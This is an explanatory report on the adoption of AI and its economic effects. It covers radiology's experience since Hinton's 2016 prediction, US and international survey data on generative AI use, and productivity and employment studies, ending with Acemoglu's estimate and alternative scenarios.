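If software did all the reading, a radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many patients, assuming the other two-thirds of the work grew in line with patient numbers. Demand growing by 5.9 per cent a year would use up that gain in ln 1.5 / ln 1.059 ≈ 7 years. More scanning also requires imaging technologists to operate the scanners, which image-reading software does not do. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 of them, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026).

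### What more general AI could change

Narrowness is the cause most likely to weaken. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that detects suspected abnormalities across the chest. It uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The same month, *Science* published a paper on a general-purpose imaging system from Alibaba (新浪网, *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*, 2026).

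General systems could also take on some of the radiologist's other work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that only 11 per cent of British departments use AI to draft reports, but 24 per cent of those say it reduces their workload, the highest share for any use. Operations and conversations with other doctors are harder to hand over to AI. Training on more varied scans should make software more reliable in new hospitals, though hospitals would still need to check its performance.

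Regulation may change more slowly. As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on knowledge and then in practice. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Better software alone would not settle who pays for its mistakes. If reading scans became much cheaper, demand would probably grow faster, which would help keep radiologists employed until they no longer had to check each scan.

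### Five dates, and Hinton's score

| Arrival date | For machine reading of scans |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | About 2019, when software beats 61% of 101 radiologists on sets of test mammograms |
| First usable product | 1990s for older software (the FDA's list begins in 1995), about 2017 for deep learning |
| Adoption threshold | A quarter of US hospitals by 2022, and over two-thirds of UK departments by 2024 |
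| Heavy use | Some breast screening programmes, but not radiology as a whole |
| Measurable effect on output | Fewer readings per mammogram in Sweden and Denmark, but no effect on workload in most UK departments that use AI to interpret images |

The 2019 result comes from *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging. The paper also reports that software only matched radiologists when researchers compared the two on ordinary screening patients.

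Hinton's prediction was about half right by the ten-year mark, November 2026. On mammograms, software can match two radiologists, though it has not clearly beaten them. On chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments, Palazón rates it equal to an ordinary radiologist but below a specialist. For most other scans, no product can do the whole reading. Hinton was also wrong that there were plenty of radiologists. His advice was worse than his prediction. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the shortage would now be much worse, and they could not have fixed it quickly because a radiologist takes years to train.

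People who considered the whole job made better predictions. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging for the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. Gans now compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. He argues that their job was at clear risk from AI, and since they are thriving, other workers should worry less. But radiologists have mostly faced narrow software, under rules that keep a doctor responsible, so their first ten years with AI are a poor guide to what general systems will do to less regulated jobs, especially those that consist mostly of one task.

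## Generative AI: how fast it has spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the spring of 2026 about 45 per cent of employed Americans said they used generative AI for their jobs. Whether generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did depends on what counts as use and which year the count starts.

### What workers say

The longest consistent record of use at work comes from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that the share of employed respondents answering yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 37 per cent a year later and 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures count a programmer who uses AI all day the same as someone who once asked a chatbot to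 draft a speech.

Other survey questions distinguish people by how often or how recently they used AI. Gallup, a polling company, asks employees how often they use AI in their role, from daily to never. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) gives the results for 23,717 employed adults in early 2026. *Does generative AI save time at work?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) gives the share of people in the quarterly survey who had used generative AI in the previous week.

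| American workers, first half of 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their role at least a few times a year | 50% | Gallup |
| Use generative AI for their job | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Used generative AI for work last week | 39% | The FRED Blog |
| Use AI in their role at least a few times a week | 28% | Gallup |
| Use AI in their role daily | 13% | Gallup |

Depending on the measure, either half or about an eighth of American workers use AI. Even among people who said they used AI at work, 30 per cent had not used it in the last week, and 24 per cent had used it every day, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

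The 45 per cent may also remain the high point for a while. In the newest wave of Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, from August 2026, 40.5 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than two or three points. A summer dip seems unlikely too, since the figure rose in the summer of 2025. The economists give no reason for the fall.

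An earlier report of falling use was a false alarm. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described a separate survey in which use at work had fallen from 46 to 37 per cent that year, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". But Bick and colleagues' figure rose by eight points between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. One survey wave is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from the 45 per cent.

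### What firms say

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks about 200,000 American businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. It has changed the question twice, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives all three wordings. The figures below for the first wording come from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), and those for the other two come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

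| Collected | What the business may have used AI for | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2025 | "Producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023), 10% (October 2025) |
| From 17 November 2025 | "Any of its business functions" | 17.3% (first survey), 24.6% (to 4 October 2026) |
| From 19 October 2026 | Any business function, but with AI renamed "Super Intelligence or SI" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

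The first change raised the figure by about seven points in a few weeks, as much as it rose over the next eleven months. The old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, which left out a lot of ordinary use. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that it missed firms that used a chatbot to write advertisements or sort their tax records. The second change, which followed a presidential executive order, hardly moved the figure, perhaps because the form explains that SI was formerly called AI.

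The old wording also gave a misleading picture of large companies. In September 2025 a widely shared chart from Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, seemed to show AI use falling among firms with at least 250 employees, with about 12 per cent answering yes. Willison finds that under the new wording about 30 per cent of these firms said yes by February 2026 and about 40 per cent by October.

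Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the Census survey, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms had 32 per cent of the employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 per cent with the 41 per cent of workers who said in November that they used generative AI. The 32 per cent is closer to that figure, and some of the remaining gap is probably due to staff using AI without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their firm.

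Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper described in @IT's Japanese report *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 78 per cent of American firms used some form of AI in the same winter, according to their executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two other figures. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but 36 per cent worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9 per cent of its business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's figure has the advantage of recording what firms did, but its customers are not a sample of all American firms.

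The Census figure is the best of these for all American firms. The best period for measuring growth is November 2025 to October 2026, because the survey question stayed the same. The share grew from 17 to 25 per cent in that time.

### Users around the world

Worldwide figures are much rougher, and AI companies supply most of them. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, collected several in June 2026. It reported that over a billion people used AI tools each month, and that OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February. It also attributed to Stanford University an estimate that generative AI had reached 53 per cent of the world's population. That would be more than 4 billion people, which is hard to reconcile with a billion monthly users, or about 12 per cent of the population.

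Use varies enormously between countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measure this for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

On an index of Claude use relative to working-age population, a country scores 1 if its share of use equals its share of working-age people. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, Australia 4.1 and South Korea 3.7, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The index rises strongly with income. In countries with low use, people mostly used Claude for programming, which made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

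The index covers one company's chatbot, so it could reflect where Claude happens to be popular. For South Korea, though, a national survey supports it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that 51.8 per cent of Korean workers had used generative AI for work by mid-2025, compared with about 35 per cent of American workers. The Korean figure counts anyone who had ever used it for work, which makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. In the week before the survey, 37.4 per cent had used it.

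Australia ranks third in the world on Anthropic's index, but its firms were the least likely to use AI among the four countries in the executive survey, at 59 per cent, compared with 65 in Germany, 71 in Britain and 78 in the United States. The two kinds of measure can differ because individuals can start using a chatbot long before their employers do.

### How much of the work

Generative AI assisted 6.3 per cent of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 per cent in the second half of 2024, according to the FRED Blog. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the last week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent. If users work average hours, it assisted 14.5 per cent of their hours at the start (4.1 / 28.2) and 16 per cent at the end (6.3 / 39.2), or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The share of work hours assisted grew by about half, and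 roughly three-quarters of that growth came from new users. By August 2026 the share of hours had fallen to 5.3 per cent.

These estimates are loose because Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people to choose from ranges, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour" of active use on the days they used it. Someone who chose that range and used AI every workday could have spent between 3 and 12.5 per cent of a 40-hour week on it.

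A newer part of the survey shows which work people do with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked people their occupation, then showed them its ten most important tasks from a government database. People marked which tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Based on four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues called adoption "widespread but shallow".

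| Share of workers who use generative AI | Detailed occupations | Detailed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| Over 70% | 1 in 6 | None |

So there is no task for which nearly all the people doing it now use AI. Often one person uses it and another with the same job and duties does not. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could do, but Bick and colleagues find that these scores explain only 5 to 53 per cent of the variation in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy use it more.

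Bick and colleagues also find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that people whose work includes one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes effort at first, but each further use then takes little. If they are right, use will deepen as today's beginners gain experience, even if the models stop improving. But the pattern would also appear if people keen on AI started earlier and used it for more things.

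Few firms use AI heavily either. Among American firms that have adopted it, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions, such as sales, that the Census Bureau lists. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent never used it. Only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours, according to Klement's *High hopes*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey in which 86 per cent of owners used AI but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. These owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

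AI use varies widely between firms and industries. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares the company's business customers by output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many per active user as typical firms, and the gap was widening. Tokens are an imperfect measure of useful work, since an agent may write thousands of them while failing at a task. In August 2026 Gallup found that 44 per cent of technology employees used AI daily, compared with 29 per cent in finance and between 8 and 17 per cent in seven other industries.

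### The year-zero problem

Comparing how fast two technologies spread requires a starting year for each. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they take to be the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and, for generative AI, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in February 2019. This choice makes generative AI's spread look slower than the usual starting date does, although they both work for micro1, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and might be expected to favour a date that makes it look faster.

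They take the older figures from American government surveys. The share of employed adults who used a computer at work was 25 per cent in 1984, 37 per cent in 1989, 46 per cent in 1993 and 56 per cent in 2003. These figures imply that the share was nearly a third in 1987, when Solow made his remark about productivity. The New York Review of Books gave it as a quarter. The share who used the internet at work was 16 per cent in 1997, 26 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in both 2001 and 2003.

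Generative AI took just over seven years to reach 45 per cent of workers, counting from GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang conclude that its spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent", because the internet reached about the same level at about the same age. Counting from ChatGPT, generative AI took three and a half years, faster than either earlier technology. The table compares the technologies at 42 per cent, the highest level in the internet figures.

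| Technology | Year zero | Years until 42% of US workers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | about 14 |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | about 10 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | about 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, February 2019 | about 7 |
| Generative AI | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to outside developers, June 2020 | about 5½ |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 3 |

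GPT-2 is a poor choice for a first usable product because it was a research model that few people outside the field ever used. GPT-3 fits the definition better because businesses could build products on it. ChatGPT is closer to the IBM PC, which made personal computers a standard purchase. Bick, Blandin and Deming make the same comparison, measuring adoption from the first mass-market version of each technology. By that measure, 39.4 per cent of adults used generative AI within two years, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported, compared with 20 per cent for the internet after two years and the same share for personal computers after three.

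Even with a fixed starting year, estimates of how fast generative AI has spread at work have changed. The working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 23 per cent of workers used generative AI in a given week in late 2024, and that work use had grown as fast as that of the personal computer. The version published in 2026 puts the late-2024 figure at 27 per cent and finds that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer.

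Comparing growth rates avoids having to choose a year zero for each technology, because a later start changes the midpoint of the logistic curve, t₀, but not the growth rate, r. If we assume a ceiling of 100 per cent for each technology, we can estimate r from two observations.

| Used at work | Period | Share of US workers | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1984–93 | 25% to 46% | 0.10 |
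| Internet | 1997–2001 | 16% to 42% | 0.33 |
| Generative AI | August 2024 to May 2026 | 33% to 45% | 0.29 |
| Generative AI | August 2024 to August 2026 | 33% to 40.5% | 0.16 |

By this measure, generative AI has recently spread a little more slowly than the internet did, or about half as fast if the August 2026 figure is right, but still faster than computers did. Its large lead when counting from ChatGPT's release comes from the first 21 months, when use rose from almost nothing to 33 per cent of workers. In the next 21 months it rose 12 points. The internet's figure did not change between 2001 and 2003, so we can't infer the ceiling from a quick rise to 40 or 45 per cent.

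The comparison also favours generative AI whichever starting dates are used. In 1984 an employer had to buy a computer before anyone could use it. Generative AI reached workers over the computers and internet connections that earlier waves had installed, and a new user could start for free. Fast early adoption shows how cheap the technology is to try, but its importance depends more on how much people go on to do with it.

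| Arrival date | For generative AI |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 2012 in Esposito and Zhang's dating, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, or 2019 for fluent text |
| First usable product | 2020 for developers, November 2022 for the public |
| Adoption threshold | 1% of US firms before September 2023, a third of US workers by mid-2024, half not yet on Bick and colleagues' question |
| Heavy use | Some occupations and a small minority of firms |
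| Measurable effect on output | Disputed |

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer an explanation for why people can adopt AI so quickly yet be so slow to use it heavily. In their April 2025 essay, they call AI a normal technology, by which they mean that it will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people in control of the process. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

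They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt. Better models speed up invention but don't necessarily speed up diffusion. Brooks drew a similar distinction between research and deployment. Radiology fits the argument well, because the law keeps a doctor responsible for each scan.

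Narayanan and Kapoor used Bick, Blandin and Deming's first results to illustrate the difference. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The economists now estimate 4.1 per cent for the second half of 2024, so the range in the essay was too low. But the gap remains. METR's estimate of the length of task that the best AI systems can complete quadrupled in the six months to February 2026, while the share of work hours assisted by AI took nearly two years to grow by half.

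There is also evidence that organisations are the constraint. In August 2026 only 26 per cent of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through their own software seemed to care more about what it could do than about its price, and that complex uses depended on giving it the right information. For some firms that means reorganising their data first, much as factories had to rebuild to use electric motors.

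The thesis is weaker on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that technologies now spread faster than they used to, yet a third of American workers took up generative AI in under two years. They can fairly reply that occasional use is not what they mean by diffusion. But then no yes-or-no survey of AI use could count against their thesis, and it has to be tested on how intensively people use AI.

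### Could capable agents speed their own spread?

In the 1960s the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps argued that educated workers speed up the spread of technology because they work out how to use it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take over this role. Earlier technologies could not do this (an electric motor could not redesign a factory), but a capable AI agent might connect a firm's databases, rewrite its old software and show its staff what to do. If so, the last stage would speed up along with the first.

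Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which a user handed over a whole task with little discussion grew from 27 to 39 per cent. Appel and colleagues note that the reason could be better models or users' growing trust in them. Among businesses that built Claude into their own software, 77 per cent of uses were automated in this broad sense, but someone at each business first had to decide to give the system access to the work. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that an agent can't sign a contract, accept liability or overrule a manager who refuses to share a database.

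So far the evidence for Korinek's effect is thin. If agents were good at fitting themselves into firms, ordinary firms should be catching up with the leaders, but OpenAI finds the gap widening. Small firms without technical staff should gain most, and they have gained a little. Under 20 per cent of firms with four or fewer employees used AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, Willison's average for them was 23.3 per cent, about the same as for firms with 20 to 49 employees. But very small firms also have fewer people to persuade, which could explain the gain without agents.

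Work hours are the measure that best supports the normal-technology view today, but they would be a poor test of the reply. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask how long people actively used AI, so a worker who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then does a day's work would report ten minutes. If agents began to integrate themselves, assisted hours could stay flat or even fall while AI did much more of the work. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI does not have this flaw. If Korinek's effect is real, firms that adopted AI in 2026 should move beyond three functions much sooner than those that adopted it in 2024.

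## Generative AI: what shows in output and productivity

American workers used generative AI in about 6 per cent of their work hours in the spring of 2026, so its effect on national output depends mainly on how much more they get done in those hours. Controlled studies often find large gains on single tasks. But most firms report no gain so far, and national statistics are about equally consistent with a small gain and no gain.

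### Studies of workers

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 444 university-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took about 40 per cent less time. Graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 0.4 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average writer to about the 66th percentile.

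Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a large software company that introduced an AI assistant for its customer-support agents in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14 to 15 per cent. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 per cent. The most skilled gained hardly anything, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

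METR, by contrast, found that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. In its trial, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial was small and used early-2025 tools, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

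Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes these studies and more than a dozen others, most of which found gains. Some found both gains and losses. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25 per cent faster and produced better work, but on a task beyond the model's abilities they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it. In Kenya, 640 small-business owners had either an AI adviser or an ordinary business guide for five months. The adviser made no significant difference on average, because owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent and those doing badly did 8 to 10 per cent worse.

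The gains tend to shrink as studies get closer to normal working conditions. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. Gains are generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change that a company made for its own reasons. Over 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Participants also often get training and instructions to use the tool, whereas in a Boston Consulting Group survey only 36 per cent of workers felt properly trained.

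Doing one task faster also speeds up only part of a job. Reading scans, for example, is only part of a radiologist's work. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI doubles their coding speed, they can produce at most 20 per cent more, and less if colleagues can't review the extra code.

We can combine these results with the figures on work hours. If people get 15 to 30 per cent more done in the 6.3 per cent of work hours in which they use AI, national output per hour is 0.9 to 1.9 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about a quarter to half a percentage point a year. This estimate is probably too high, since people spend some of the time they save on things other than work.

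### What executives report

The four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives gives a lower figure, an estimated average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69 per cent said their firms used AI, but 89 per cent reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment.

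The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with labour productivity rising 1.4 per cent, employment falling 0.7 per cent and output rising about 0.8 per cent. They expected about two-thirds of the job reductions to come from hiring fewer people. Most of them had yet to see any effect, so these are mainly statements of intent.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Richmond in August 2026, reports on another survey of American executives. Like Bick and colleagues, the researchers find that adoption is widespread but shallow. An earlier version, which Imas summarises, covered nearly 750 chief financial officers. The researchers used the revenue effects these officers reported to calculate that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and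 highly skilled services, and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The officers expected these gains to roughly double in 2026.

The officers also believed AI had helped more than could be seen in their revenue. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from new products and from reaching more customers, which may take time to produce sales. The officers may also be overestimating how much AI helped, as METR's programmers did.

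### National statistics in 2026

American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026. However, they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

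Other economists see the first gains from AI in the 2026 data. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, calculated early in the year that output per hour was 2.2 per cent above what the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. He now agrees with Brynjolfsson that AI accounts for some of the growth, according to Imas, who reached the same view in March.

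Furman's growth rates show roughly when the pickup began. Output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year over six years, 2.5 per cent a year over the last two of those years and 2.8 per cent in the final year. Growth in the first four years therefore averaged (6 × 2.2 − 2 × 2.5) / 4 = 2.05 per cent a year.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 2010s | about 1.5 |
| 2020–23 | about 2.05 |
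| 2024 | about 2.2 |
| 2025 | 2.8 |

In 2024 and 2025, growth averaged about one percentage point more than in the 2010s. Just over half of the increase was already there in 2020–23, when generative AI was new or not yet on sale, which supports Carollo and colleagues. Based on the calculation from work hours, AI could account for roughly the remaining 0.45 points a year, so Furman and Brynjolfsson could be right about that part.

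AI is only one possible cause, however. Statisticians often revise the figures for recent years, and some of the growth may come from a strong economy, as Gordon argued about the late 1990s. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that is designed to remove this effect. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2 per cent in the year to the end of 2025. The correction is an estimate, but a gap this large makes it risky to credit AI based on one good year. Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not anyone uses them productively, much as making computers did in the 1990s.

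A better test is to compare industries. If AI is raising productivity, growth should speed up most where people can use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. They found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, both before and after generative AI arrived. They found no clear break in any of the three trends, and describe the economy as in a "buildout phase", with heavy investment and few broad effects yet.

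Soto and colleagues also explain why a real gain might not show up in the statistics. Statisticians often calculate a service industry's output from its revenue. If AI lets translators charge half as much per document, and they translate the same number, their revenue halves. Measured output falls too, unless the official price index records the whole price cut. The unrecorded cost of reorganising firms, which produces the J-curve, would also hide some of the gain.

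### Jobs, and why payrolls can't settle the question

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to government records of their pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found almost no effect on earnings, hours or wages two years after the release, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 per cent of users, such as checking AI output.

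In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Revelio Labs, which analyses online job profiles, repeated the study. By August 2026 it put the gap at 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for workers of all ages, according to Esposito and Zhang.

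Both findings can be true, because firms can hire fewer young people even if AI doesn't change the pay and hours of people who already have jobs. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired as many early-career workers as others did. The American decline may therefore have partly local causes, such as the rise in interest rates and the cutbacks in hiring by technology companies at about the time ChatGPT came out.

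Total employment is weak evidence either way. Esposito and Zhang modelled an economy in which the computing behind AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and starting a new product takes founders less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives overnight, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent at once, because firms need less labour for what they already sell and can't find new customers immediately. If it spreads over seven years, which they consider close to the actual pace of adoption, paid hours never fall more than 0.23 per cent below the level without AI. Each year firms save labour on only a few more tasks, while cost savings from earlier years let them sell more and let new firms start. Hours return to normal after about seven years.

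The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so a dip of 0.23 per cent is about 370,000 jobs lost over nearly four years, or fewer than 100,000 a year. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that its job count for March had probably been 911,000 too high. An effect less than half the size of that error would be almost impossible to see, so the payroll data look the same whether AI is spreading over seven years or having no effect.

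Comparisons between industries are not very informative yet. Since late 2022, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT have cut more jobs in industries more exposed to language models, by 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 1.9. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 4.8 points more job losses in the exposed industries to 2.6 points fewer.

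The data rule out a sudden arrival. In the model, even a gain that spread over two years would have cut paid hours by 1 to 2 per cent if firms were slow to expand, and employment would have visibly stalled. The exact figures depend on how quickly the model assumes firms can expand. Esposito and Zhang expect a slow effect to appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one. The evidence on young workers is therefore more informative than the national total.

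### Acemoglu's estimate

Since today's statistics can't show how large the gains will become, economists also estimate them from the tasks that AI could do. The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a Nobel laureate. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

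If a tenth of all costs fall by a fifth, the economy can make the same output with 2 per cent fewer resources. Acemoglu calculated each factor from two others. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his figures:

- AI could help with tasks that make up 20 per cent of the economy, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of these. The share affected is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 per cent.
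- AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is 53.5 per cent of their total cost. The average cost saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 per cent.

The gain in total factor productivity is then 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu suspects even this is too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In June 2026 he gave a figure of about 0.55 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

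Acemoglu defended the forecast in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. The essay reached a wide audience in October, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, summarised it on X (Rediff, *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*). His summary gives the gain as "roughly 1.5% added to GDP over 10 years". According to Business Today, Acemoglu described his estimate as "no more than a guesstimate". The GDP figure is larger than the productivity figure because it includes the output of extra capital. If capital grew in step with output, a 0.66 per cent gain in productivity would raise GDP by about 1.1 per cent (0.66 / 0.6, where 0.6 is labour's share of income). Reaching 1.5 per cent requires a bigger investment boom.

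Other economists have put different figures into much the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a gain ten times as large in 2024. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an institute run by Anthropic, considers three scenarios for the years to 2030. The two italic rows in the table below use hypothetical inputs. The first assumes much better AI but keeps Acemoglu's slow adoption, and the second assumes faster adoption as well.

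| | Tasks AI could help with | Share of these affected | Labour cost saving | Labour's share | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| *Better AI, same adoption* | 50% | 23% | 60% | 53.5% | 3.7% in ten years |
| *Better AI, faster adoption* | 50% | 50% | 60% | 53.5% | 8.0% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
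| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, so multiplying the percentages in their rows gives a somewhat lower result than theirs.)

Larger savings alone would not produce a large gain. Even if AI did all the affected work for nothing, Acemoglu's other figures would limit the gain to 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 = 2.5 per cent. A large gain requires AI to affect a much larger share of tasks.

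Recent progress in AI casts most doubt on two of Acemoglu's inputs. The 20 per cent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could help with at the time, before AI agents could complete software tasks that take a professional many hours. The 27 per cent is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent and the 14 per cent for customer-support workers, two studies in which a person did the job with an AI assistant's help. An agent that does the whole task could save far more.

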